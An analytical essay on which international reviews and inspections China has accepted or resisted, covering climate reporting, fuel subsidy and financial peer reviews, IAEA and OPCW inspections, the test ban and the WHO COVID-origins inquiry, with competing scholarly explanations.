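The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the separate arrangements for rich and developing countries with one system. All parties report every two years, although developing countries can claim flexibility where they lack capacity. China submitted its first report under these rules on time, at the end of December 2024, and its second is due by the end of December 2026. Expert reviewers check each report against the common rules, recommend improvements and publish their conclusions, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough.

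Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers normally visit a country's capital to review its first report, but a developing country that claims flexibility can choose to be reviewed from abroad. A visiting team meets officials and examines data and methods, but it cannot enter a site against the government's wishes. So China accepted regular outside review of its emissions figures without agreeing to the kind of verification it had resisted in 2009. The United States, which had demanded the checks, left the agreement in January 2026.

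### Reviewing a rival's fuel subsidies

In 2009 the members of the G20 promised to phase out inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption. They did not agree on which subsidies were inefficient, so each government could decide that its own were not. In December 2013 China and the United States announced that they would review each other's subsidies. According to China Dialogue's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Reform in China*, the United States proposed the reviews and China accepted.

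The two governments negotiated the terms of reference and invited others to join. Green Fiscal Policy Network's *G20 peer review of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies* lists the members of both teams:

| | Review of China | Review of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | OECD | OECD |
| Governments | United States, Germany, Indonesia | China, Germany, Mexico |
| Other organisation | IMF | None |

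Each review started with a self-report by the country under review. China's self-report, *G20 Voluntary Peer Review by China and the United States* (2016), drew on documents from the planning agency, the finance, environment and housing ministries, the tax authority and the energy regulator. Liu's *China to reform fossil fuel subsidies* calls it China's first systematic review of fossil fuel subsidies across departments. The process took two years and produced four reports, a self-report and a peer review for each country. Both governments let the OECD publish them in September 2016, as China hosted the G20 summit in Hangzhou.

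China named nine subsidies in need of reform, worth roughly RMB 97 billion (about $14.5 billion) a year. The United States listed 16 tax breaks for producers of oil, gas and coal, along with a programme that helps poor households pay their heating bills, at a combined cost of about $8 billion a year. The totals aren't a fair measure of which country subsidised more, because each government had a large say in what to count.

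*China's Efforts to Phase Out and Rationalise its Inefficient Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (2016) covers each stage of the supply chain and discusses measures the review team had identified as well as those China had nominated. It also highlights the central role of state-owned companies that control several stages. Support can pass between parts of such a company without appearing in a government budget, which makes it hard for outsiders to find. Chinese officials had the same opportunity to question American policy in the companion report, *The United States' Efforts to Phase Out and Rationalise its Inefficient Fossil-Fuel Subsidies*.

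The OECD praised both countries for their openness, but it chaired both teams and so had a stake in the exercise's success. Other countries followed their example. Germany and Mexico reviewed each other next, and *Italy's Effort to Phase Out and Rationalise its Fossil-Fuel Subsidies* describes Italy and Indonesia as the third pair.

The review's effect on the subsidies themselves is less impressive. The reports outlined how China could proceed, but no outsider could hold it to a deadline. NRDC, an American environmental group, regretted in *US-China Peer Reviews* that the G20 leaders had not set an end date at Hangzhou. The following April, the G20 Research Group's *2016 G20 Hangzhou Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2017) gave China a score of partial compliance with the subsidy pledge. Germany, France and Japan all scored no compliance, but seven months is too short a time to credit the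 review for China's better score. In the United States, Congress had already refused Obama's repeated requests to repeal most of the tax breaks, and it left most of them in place afterwards.

China let American officials question its energy policy for two years and published what they wrote. At the time, the two governments were cooperating unusually well on climate, and both wanted a success to announce. They have not repeated the exercise.

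### A failing grade from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its members commit to periodic peer reviews, and it publishes the reports. In China's 2015 country review, a team led by Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, examined how China guarded against risks to the whole financial system and controlled lending outside banks. The team found good progress, according to a copy of the announcement on Digital Finance Analytics.

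The October 2026 review was much less favorable. It assessed whether governments could lend to a large failing bank for long enough to close or restructure it in an orderly way. Such lending is meant to be a last resort after private funds run out. The terms of reference, the FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026), applied the same standard to all members. They based the review mainly on members' answers to a questionnaire and did not require anyone to visit a Chinese bank.

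The FSB rated mainland China "materially non-compliant" overall, as Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获"重大不合规"评级* (2026) reported. China got the same rating on two of the main tests, which concerned whether the money would credibly be available and whether the arrangements discouraged moral hazard, the temptation for banks to take risks because others will bear the losses. But the FSB found it largely compliant on recovering public losses afterwards. China's deposit insurance fund and its financial stability fund were both below their target size. The central bank was supposed to be able to lend to the deposit insurance fund, but officials had not finished working out how this would work.

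Like China, most of the 19 jurisdictions fell short of the standard. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully met it. About half had material shortcomings, according to ПРАЙМ's *Большинство стран G20 потенциально не готовы к банковскому кризису* (2026), a Russian news report that quotes the FSB. Wood (2026), in *Q&A*, noted that the European Union also received a failing grade. Hong Kong's result may have been awkward for Beijing, but it also showed that a Chinese jurisdiction could meet the standard.

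The FSB decides by consensus, and China's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator all have seats. Chinese officials may have argued over the rating in private, but they did not prevent its publication. Two days later Caixin, which operates under Chinese censorship, put "materially non-compliant" in its headline.

### What separates the cooperative cases from the defensive ones

The harshness of the findings doesn't distinguish the reviews China cooperated with from those it resisted, since the FSB's rating was blunter than many of the recommendations that China rejected in Geneva. Publication doesn't distinguish them either, because critical documents from all these reviews are public. China also cooperated with the subsidy review even though American officials sat on the team.

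China's behavior depended partly on whether it faced the review alone. It answered written questions from WTO members when every member had to, but refused when the procedure applied only to China. The IMF exchange-rate dispute loosely fits this pattern, because the 2007 rules covered all members but China saw itself as their target. But equal treatment was not enough in the Universal Periodic Review, which every UN member undergoes.

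China's response to reviewers varies with the subject. It cooperated when they criticised how well its officials ran a bank fund or counted emissions. It was defensive when reviewers questioned its rule in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong or its treatment of critics, which it describes as matters of sovereignty and national security. Even in the human rights review, it accepted most recommendations on poverty, health and education.

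China also distinguished between giving outsiders information and letting them decide what to check. It resisted verification at the Copenhagen climate talks but later accepted expert review of its emissions reports. In 2024 it agreed to consider inviting UN human rights experts but refused them unhindered access. The climate case is better evidence of this distinction because the subject stayed the same while the terms of the review changed.

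## When has China admitted inspectors, and when has it refused?

By March 2025 China had received 710 on-site inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, most of them at civilian factories. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect nuclear sites from a list that China draws up itself. But in July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. It has not sent the IAEA a report on its civil plutonium since 2017.

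### Nuclear safeguards by invitation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, although they must pursue negotiations on disarmament. Other members promise never to acquire any and must put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which check that none of it goes into a bomb. The five have no such obligation, since the check would make little sense in a country that may legally build bombs.

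Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that it is unfair for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to require safeguards only of them. The five nuclear-weapon states responded by voluntarily accepting safeguards at some of their civilian facilities, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear policy (2026). China was the last to do so. Its delegate surprised the other delegations by announcing the offer at the IAEA's 1985 conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. No treaty required the offer. China had joined the IAEA only a year earlier and did not join the NPT until 1992. The safeguards agreement took effect in September 1989.

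Under this "voluntary offer" agreement, China gives the IAEA a list of facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The list has 30 facilities, including power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only two of them, a power reactor and an enrichment plant.

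| Country | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---:|
| France | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| China | 2 |
| Russia | 1 |
| United States | 1 |

The IAEA has a limited budget and learns little about the spread of nuclear weapons by counting uranium in a country that already has them, so the low number does not show that China is keeping inspectors out. That year it inspected three of France's 17 eligible facilities, in ten visits. The IAEA does not publish how many visits it made in China.

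China's choice of which facilities to open to inspection matters more. China has 59 commercial reactors, so it must have left many off its list of 30 facilities. The ministry's description of the list also mentions no reprocessing plant, where workers separate plutonium from used fuel. A nuclear-weapon state can also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that safeguarded material in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

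China also signed an additional protocol, a second agreement that most countries use to give the IAEA broader powers. It took effect in March 2002, and China often points out that no other nuclear-weapon state had one in force by then. But China's version leaves out complementary access, the most intrusive part of the standard text. Complementary access lets inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons visit places beyond the usual inspection points, often with a day's notice, to look for undeclared work. China's protocol requires it to supply information, mainly about its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Russia's also lacks complementary access, while the British and French versions include a limited form and the American one is close to the standard text.

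China demands more of other countries than of itself. Since the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, Chinese diplomats have repeatedly put the deal on the IAEA's agenda. At the agency's 2025 conference they called for "the highest non-proliferation standards". Australia has no nuclear weapons and must accept full safeguards, so this is not quite a double standard, but it does show that China sees the value of strict inspection when a rival is being inspected.

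### The plutonium reports that stopped

Nine countries, including China, agreed in the late 1990s to publish their stocks of civil plutonium every year. They wanted to reassure others about a material that can fuel reactors or bombs. The arrangement involves no inspectors and is not a treaty, so a country that stops reporting faces no formal penalty.

China's last report on its civilian plutonium, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), covered its stock at the end of 2016. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists that stock as 40.9 kg. As of March 2026, China had filed no reports for 2017 through 2024. The United States skipped its report for 2023 but resumed the following year, and Russia has kept reporting.

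The declared civil stock of 40.9 kg was small, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's measure of roughly 8 kg each. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, puts China's military plutonium at 2.9 tons, about 70 times as much. China would have had little to hide if its civil stock had stayed that small.

China does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped. Outsiders find the timing suspicious because in late 2017 China began building the first of two large breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It is also building new reprocessing plants. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* reported in 2021 that nobody outside the Chinese government and the companies involved knew whether the plutonium was meant only for energy. China has since greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal, which makes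 a military motive more plausible. But it has planned breeder reactors for decades to stretch its uranium supply, and its silence does not prove how it will use the plutonium.

Chinese officials argue against such disclosures on the grounds that a weaker nuclear power loses more by revealing its capabilities, so each country should decide for itself how much to reveal. They regard China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency. That promise is a statement of intent, which other governments cannot verify by counting weapons.

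China supports a treaty that would ban the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, with international verification. Such a treaty would probably let inspectors into Chinese plants that they cannot enter now. However, China insists on negotiating it only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block progress. The Conference has produced no treaty since 1996, so China's support has not yet required it to accept new inspections.

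In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to Plant 816, a nuclear site in Chongqing that it had abandoned when construction was 85% complete. The visitors could see that China had once given up a large military project, but they learned nothing about the plants China operates today.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, with no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Many ordinary factories make or use chemicals that could go into a weapon, so members must declare such plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and let its inspectors in.

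A routine inspection works roughly like this:

1. The government declares its plants each year, along with the relevant chemicals they make, use or trade.
2. The OPCW picks a plant. It concentrates on chemicals that pose a greater risk, but the choice is partly random, so a company cannot be sure when its turn will come.
3. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice for plants handling the more dangerous industrial chemicals and at least 120 hours for the rest.
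4. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. They want to know whether the plant is making what the government declared and whether there is any sign of a banned chemical.
5. They discuss their findings with the host and write a confidential report.

The factory can protect trade secrets unrelated to the convention, but foreign officials still enter a working plant, often a private one, and look for evidence that the government's declaration is false.

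China has declared more industrial plants and received more inspections than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, of which 508 were at civilian industrial sites. The other 193 include visits to sites holding chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China. The total had reached 710 by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

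China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) to the OPCW reports that the country has received 33 industry inspections a year for three years running. That would be about one in seven of the 241 inspections in the worldwide programme that the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for restoring. Inspectors still do not visit most Chinese plants in any given year, partly because the convention limits how many inspections of lower-risk kinds of plant one country must host.

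China's delegation added that the industry inspections had not raised "a single issue requiring further attention". Outsiders can't confirm this because the inspection reports are confidential. The number of visits is better evidence, since the OPCW and other members would know if China had invented the number. China has also set up an office in its industry ministry to run the daily work of handling inspections. Provinces have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries.

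This is the clearest evidence in the record that China will accept intrusive inspection of its industry. China agreed to the obligation in advance and does not get to approve each visit. Competitors in Europe, Japan and the United States have the same obligation, so inspections put Chinese companies at no special disadvantage. The plants are civilian, so most hold few military secrets.

China also benefits from the convention. Japanese troops buried or dumped chemical weapons across China at the end of the Second World War, and these have since turned up in more than 120 places. During the treaty negotiations, China insisted on provisions on abandoned weapons. The convention requires Japan to pay for the destruction, and China wants the OPCW to verify the work more closely because Japan has missed four deadlines. It would be awkward for China to ask for this while turning inspectors away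 from its own factories.

China hosts OPCW inspections, but since at least 2023 it has called for changes to the industry inspections so that they better reflect today's chemical industry. It also objects to some of the OPCW's newer work, particularly the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks, which members approved in a 2018 vote despite China's opposition. Chinese diplomats argue that all members should decide such matters, preferably by consensus.

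### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections can find cheating only at plants that the government has declared. For other sites, the convention allows challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

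The host still has some protection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive before letting them inside the site's perimeter. It may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the team can enter. But it has to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is not a chemical weapon.

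China worried about this procedure throughout the negotiations and was among the countries that wanted stronger protection against abuse. An incident soon afterwards illustrated its concern. In the summer of 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before China agreed to let Saudi officials search it in the port of Dammam with American advisers present. The search found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise. Although the inspection cleared China, many Chinese officials remembered the episode mainly as a humiliation.

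The People's Republic of China's *Position Paper* (2008) makes an argument that fits this experience, though it does not mention the ship. China accepts challenge inspections as "an important and unique verification tool", but it wants members to try consultation first whenever possible and wants a penalty for any country that abuses the right to request an inspection. The paper also lists practical matters that members had not settled, such as the form of the notification and the equipment inspectors may bring.

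Each of these requests is reasonable on its own. Consultation could clear up an honest misunderstanding, and a false accusation does harm. But a guilty government could use a long consultation to move the evidence. Penalties are harder to justify, because a country acting on secret intelligence may be wrong in good faith, and the fear of punishment could discourage it from asking for an inspection. The convention already lets the Executive Council consider whether an inspection request was abusive and whether the country that made it should pay the costs.

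No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, so China has never refused one or had to open a military site within days of an accusation.

### Inspections under a test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. China signed it in September 1996 but has not ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, including China, have ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Many analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

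If the treaty were in force, a member that suspected a secret explosion could request an on-site inspection. The team would have to arrive within six days of the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks and other traces. China tried to make inspections harder to start. It wanted approval to require two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, while the United States wanted a simple majority. They settled on 30 votes. China also tried to stop members from using their own spy satellites and other intelligence to justify a request, but mostly failed.

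An inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas one under the test ban needs a majority's approval. The test ban's rule suits a country that fears politically motivated accusations, although several other governments, including some American allies, also wanted some check on inspection requests.

China cooperates with the parts of the treaty that already operate. It agreed to host 11 stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles, along with one laboratory. By April 2026 it had built all but one, and the treaty organisation had certified six. The remaining station, planned for near Beijing, still has no site almost 30 years after China signed the treaty. China has been the organisation's second-largest funder since 2020 and has helped negotiate the manual that inspectors would follow.

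The lack of inspections is now a practical problem. Early in 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, as Cadell reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, called this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China says it has kept its testing moratorium and done nothing contrary to the treaty. An inspection might have helped settle the dispute, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

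### The search for the origin of COVID-19

The WHO has no inspectors like those of the IAEA and OPCW. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report dangerous outbreaks and answer the WHO's questions about them, but they do not have to let its experts into a laboratory. Each step of the work in China therefore depended on Chinese consent.

In April 2020 Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, suggested giving the WHO's investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China reacted angrily and soon restricted imports of Australian barley and beef, though it gave technical reasons. In May the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members meet, asked for a much milder inquiry into how the virus had reached humans, and China joined the consensus.

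#### The joint mission

The WHO and China agreed that summer that Chinese scientists would do most of the initial research and that 17 international experts would examine it with 17 Chinese counterparts. The foreign experts reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, after a delay over their permits that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly criticised. They spent two of their four weeks in quarantine, then visited hospitals, the Huanan food market and several laboratories, including a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

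The joint report, published on 30 March 2021, rated it likely to very likely that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had escaped from a laboratory. The same day, Tedros said that the team had struggled to get raw data and had not assessed the laboratory theory extensively enough.

The data dispute centred on 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. Foreign members of the team had asked for anonymised records of each case and received mostly summaries. Chinese officials cited patient privacy and said the experts had been able to look at the important data in Wuhan but could not copy the records or take them abroad.

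The joint format also affected what the report could recommend. That August, Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, told Danish television that the Chinese side had agreed to include the laboratory theory only if the report did not propose specific further studies of it. The report's low rating for the theory is therefore weak evidence that further work was unnecessary.

#### The refusal in July 2021

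On 16 July Tedros proposed a second phase that included more work on the markets and on animals, and audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area where doctors had found the first cases. Six days later Zeng Yixin, a vice minister at China's National Health Commission, said that China could not accept the plan and that it showed "arrogance toward science".

Chinese officials objected that the joint report had already found a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, so there was no point in investigating it again in China. They wanted the next phase to search for early cases and animal hosts in other countries. They also called the plan political and denied that anyone at the Wuhan institute had caught the virus before the outbreak.

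The complaint about politics had some basis. In May, President Joe Biden had given American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origins, including the possibility of a laboratory accident. That January, the State Department had also alleged that the institute did secret research for the Chinese military, which China denied. An audit could have exposed China to blame for a disaster that had already killed millions of people, and perhaps to demands for compensation. Even an innocent government had some reason to refuse, though a guilty one had a much stronger reason, so we cannot tell from the refusal which China was.

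#### What the WHO still lacks

The WHO then set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new diseases. In June 2025, the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China had not provided them.

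Some useful evidence came out by accident. In early 2023, foreign scientists found an online database containing genetic data from swabs that Chinese researchers had collected at the Huanan market three years earlier. The data disappeared after the scientists contacted the Chinese team, which published its own analysis that April.

China says it has done its share. In a white paper of April 2025, it argued that the next stage of the search should take place in the United States. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also stresses that China gave the world the complete genome of the virus, which it did in January 2020. That was very useful for making tests and vaccines, but it didn't meet the WHO's later requests. In the same document, the ministry also calls for a binding treaty to verify the ban on biological weapons. Such a treaty would presumably require some access to Chinese laboratories,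 under rules that China had helped to write.

### Is there a general refusal?

The cases differ in much more than whether China said yes.

| Case | Legal basis | Who else is bound | Military sensitivity | Timing | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Voluntary agreement | The other four nuclear-weapon states have similar ones | High in general, lower at the listed sites | Regular | Accepts inspection at sites it lists |
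| Routine chemical inspections | Treaty in force | All 193 members | Mostly low | Regular, with days of notice | Accepts |
| Chemical challenge inspections | Treaty in force | All 193 members | Possibly very high | After an accusation | Accepts in principle, wants limits, never tested |
| Test-ban inspections | Treaty not in force | Nobody yet | Very high | After a suspected explosion | Helped to write the rules, has not ratified |
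| Audits of Wuhan laboratories | None | Nobody | Disputed | During a pandemic, amid accusations | Refused |

China has no general policy of refusing inspection. It has let foreign inspectors into its chemical industry more than 500 times, and it offered nuclear sites to the IAEA before it joined the NPT. Its refusal of a proposal over Wuhan was serious, but no treaty obliged China to accept it.

The routine inspections China accepts are at sites its government has declared or listed beforehand. Nobody has yet used a treaty to demand entry to a Chinese site that the government had kept off its lists, so the record does not establish that China would admit inspectors wherever a treaty required it.

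## What explains which reviews China accepts?

China took part in every regime below except the World Health Organization's proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which it refused. It took part only defensively in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) transitional review and the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights.

| Regime | How China consents | Standard | Access | Publication | After a bad result |
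|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF mutual evaluation | By joining | 40 Recommendations, 11 outcomes | Interviews, documents, statistics | Always | Extra reporting, possible grey-listing |
| IMF Article IV consultation | By joining | Economic stability | Interviews, official data | If China agrees | Nothing formal |
| IRRS mission | Each time | IAEA safety standards | Interviews, files, watching the regulator work | China decides | Follow-up, if China invites it |
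| Financial Stability Board review | By joining | Agreed financial standards | Mainly a questionnaire | Always | Nothing formal |
| WTO transitional review | By joining | China's entry promises | Questions at meetings | Questions and minutes | Possible recommendations |
| Universal Periodic Review | By UN membership | Human rights commitments | Government report, session in Geneva | Always | Nothing formal |
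| Fuel subsidy review | Once, with the United States | A G20 pledge that each country interprets | Self-report, questions from reviewers | Both governments agreed | Nothing formal |
| Paris Agreement review | By joining | Common reporting rules | Emissions data, officials | Always | Recommendations |
| Nuclear safeguards | By a separate agreement | Declared material stays in peaceful use | Sites on China's list | Overall conclusions only | The IAEA's board can report a breach |
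| Routine chemical inspections | By joining | The plant's declaration | Declared plants, samples | Confidential | Members can restrict a violator's rights |
| Wuhan laboratory audits | Each time | None agreed | Laboratories | Not settled | Not settled |

No single column in the table separates the regimes China cooperated with from those it resisted. For example, China consented to both the FATF review and the transitional review by joining the organizations that ran them, but it was far more open with the FATF.

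### Three books from before Xi Jinping

Most scholars have studied the broader question of when China follows international rules. Three books published before Xi took power in 2012 gave fairly hopeful answers.

Kent's *Beyond Compliance* examines China's dealings since the 1970s with bodies including the IMF, the WTO, the International Labour Organization and the UN Committee Against Torture. Kent concluded that long membership gradually changed how China behaved. A review of the book, *Beyond Compliance* (2008), describes cooperation that went beyond formal compliance to include new attitudes and domestic reform.

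In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) studied Chinese diplomats in four arms control and security forums between 1980 and 2000, including the test ban negotiations, to see whether contact with foreigners changed their conduct through imitation, the wish for approval, or persuasion. As the diplomats dealt more with foreign counterparts, China accepted tighter limits on itself, even where this did not add to its power.

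Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter's *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011) compared the two countries through case histories in five areas: the use of force, economic surveillance, nuclear non-proliferation, climate, and financial regulation. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2012) debated the book with Foot and Walter in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18*. One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, summarised its main finding as being that China had moved closer to international norms in every area except economic surveillance.

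Because of that exception, these books can only partly explain which reviews China accepts. Economic surveillance is the IMF's job, and China has let the IMF publish its criticism after every consultation since 2010, though a government can host a review every year and still ignore the advice.

Foot and Walter also left out human rights. Another reviewer, Miles Kahler, objected that this made China's record look better than it was. Foot and Walter denied that it much affected their conclusions about rules. Leaving out human rights would matter a great deal in a study of reviews, since that is where China has been most defensive.

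### Six explanations

#### The cost of staying out

The FATF is the best example of a regime where staying out would have hurt China. In June 2007, the month China joined, the Associated Press reported that membership would help its state banks expand overseas, because many regulators, including the US Federal Reserve, treated the FATF's endorsement of a bank's home country as a key measure of whether the bank was fit to operate abroad (reposted on a blog as *China approved to joint task force on money laundering*, 2012).

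China's legislature passed the country's first anti-money-laundering law in late 2006 so that China could join the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). While officials were still drafting the law, the South China Morning Post reported that membership depended on it. After the law passed, Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007) quoted the FATF as saying that much work remained in key areas and that China had proposed a detailed programme for doing it.

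IMF reviews don't fit this explanation, because China does not need the IMF's loans and could refuse publication without a penalty. IRRS missions fit only loosely. A good report might reassure foreign buyers of Chinese reactors, but Pakistan was already buying them before the first mission in 2010, and Britain's regulator spent five years doing its own check of a Chinese design.

Serious consequences for refusing a review are also more likely to make a country attend than to make it speak frankly. Leaving the WTO would have hurt China badly, so it attended the transitional review for ten years, but it disclosed as little as it could.

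#### Agencies that want outside support

In the roundtable, Kahler observed that Chinese leaders often "borrowed" international norms to strengthen particular agencies or overcome opposition to economic reform. The nuclear regulator is a good example, because IAEA teams repeatedly told the rest of the government to give it more staff, money and legal authority.

The central bank used the FATF in a similar way. The People's Bank of China's April 2019 statement, *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures*, lists weak rules for businesses outside finance, unclear company ownership and gaps in UN sanctions. China's reply in the IMF's summary had not addressed any of the three. Fixing them would give the central bank more authority over matters outside its own remit.

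The bank was vaguer about its own faults. The assessors had doubts about the independence of its financial intelligence unit, but the bank described these only as a recommendation to improve the unit's "working procedures". It also said that some of the report's findings were inappropriate because of differences in law and culture and the limits of the evaluation procedure, but it didn't name any. It said China would adopt suitable recommendations on the basis of its "national conditions".

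Chemical inspections are the counterexample. China has accepted hundreds of them, even though they created work for the industry ministry and local officials, and no agency can use the reports against a rival because they are confidential.

#### Influence inside the reviewing body

China wants more votes at the IMF, and cooperating with IMF reviews presumably helps its case. At the FATF, some critics expected Chinese influence to weaken the reviews. The Washington research institute FDD (2019) warned that a Chinese FATF president might neglect serious problems because they drew attention to China's own failings. The FATF nevertheless refused to raise China's rating on its financial intelligence unit in the 2020 follow-up.

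China was only an observer at the FATF when assessors visited in 2006, so it accepted scrutiny before it had a member's say. Existing influence therefore cannot explain how the relationship began. The hope of gaining influence may have mattered, but that motive is hard to distinguish from the wish to help China's banks.

Influence does not guarantee cooperation either. China has sat on the UN Human Rights Council for most of its existence and has many supporters there, yet it resists much of the Council's review. It also had plenty of influence at the World Health Organization when it refused the laboratory audits.

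A more useful version of this explanation concerns bargaining power. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, summarise a theory by Kastner, Pearson and Rector that a rising power's approach to an institution depends on how good its alternatives are and how badly other states need its cooperation. The IMF exchange rate dispute fits this theory, since the Fund dropped the label China objected to at a time when it wanted China's help in a financial crisis.

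#### Equal treatment

The best evidence for this explanation is that China cooperated with the WTO's ordinary reviews but not with the one that applied only to China. However, the FATF also singled China out at first, and China tolerated it.

A diplomatic cable, US Embassy Beijing's *China* (2008), records that China agreed to special procedures when it joined, including a progress report at every Plenary. In July 2008 the central bank's head of anti-money-laundering asked the United States to support dropping them. China will apparently accept unequal terms to join, then try to get rid of them. However, equal terms did not make it cooperative in the Universal Periodic Review.

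#### Control over scope and publication

China had a large say in the IRRS missions, the fuel subsidy review and nuclear safeguards. It could leave out subjects or sites and keep the IRRS and subsidy reports private. It had no such power over FATF evaluations or the Financial Stability Board's failing grade, and it does not choose which chemical plants inspectors visit.

What China stood to lose by refusing helps explain these cases. When it could stay away without losing much, it accepted only reviews that gave it considerable control, but it settled for much less control when review came with a membership it valued. This pattern partly reflects how the reviews are designed, because organisations that rely on invitations have to offer attractive terms to everyone.

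Control was not enough in Wuhan, where China refused a second phase although it had done much to shape the first.

#### Low sensitivity

Foot and Walter argued that a norm's fit with domestic values matters most when the norm directly affects how a country organises its social and political life. Weiss and Wallace developed the related idea of centrality, which is how closely the government connects an issue with its own survival. They identify nationalism, economic growth and public safety as three sources of the Communist Party's support. Taiwan and control of the internet are central by this measure, while UN peacekeeping is not.

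Naming these sources in advance avoids the circular argument of calling a subject sensitive because China resisted a review of it, then citing that sensitivity to explain the resistance.

The idea explains China's record well on Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, but less well on economic and safety reviews. Growth is central to the Party's support, yet China lets IMF staff publish criticism of its economic policies. China also invited foreigners to examine its nuclear safety three times, even though this is a matter of public safety. In both areas, outside advice might help the government deliver what people expect of it, whereas criticism of its rule in Xinjiang does not.

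The FATF evaluation also covered sensitive matters, such as corrupt officials and sanctions on Iran. The embassy cable shows that the central bank was unhappy in 2008 with draft FATF guidance on those sanctions. Ten years later the bank let the assessors ask about them, though its officials gave incomplete answers.

Milder terms seem to have won China over on climate after Copenhagen, but Weiss and Wallace point out that Chinese politics changed as well. The US embassy in Beijing had begun publishing hourly air pollution readings in 2008, and by late 2011 the public and some of the elite were angry about smog. Coal causes much of both the smog and the carbon dioxide, so cutting emissions became more popular at home. Weiss and Wallace think economic growth regained priority around 2018, but China still filed its first Paris report on time in 2024, so the milder terms probably mattered too.

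### What changed under Xi

More recent studies are less hopeful than *Beyond Compliance* or *Social States*. Masuda (2023), in *China and the Liberal International Order*, contrasts Hu Jintao, who tried to adapt China to the existing economic system, with Xi, who puts more emphasis on new rules and institutions. Jones and Yeo (2022), in *China and the Challenge to Global Order*, go further and argue that China now tries to subvert long-standing arrangements in several areas, though not all.

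Johnston (2019) argues in *China in a World of Orders* that there are separate international orders for trade, human rights, the military and so on, rather than one system that China either supports or opposes. China supports some of these orders, opposes others and partly supports the rest.

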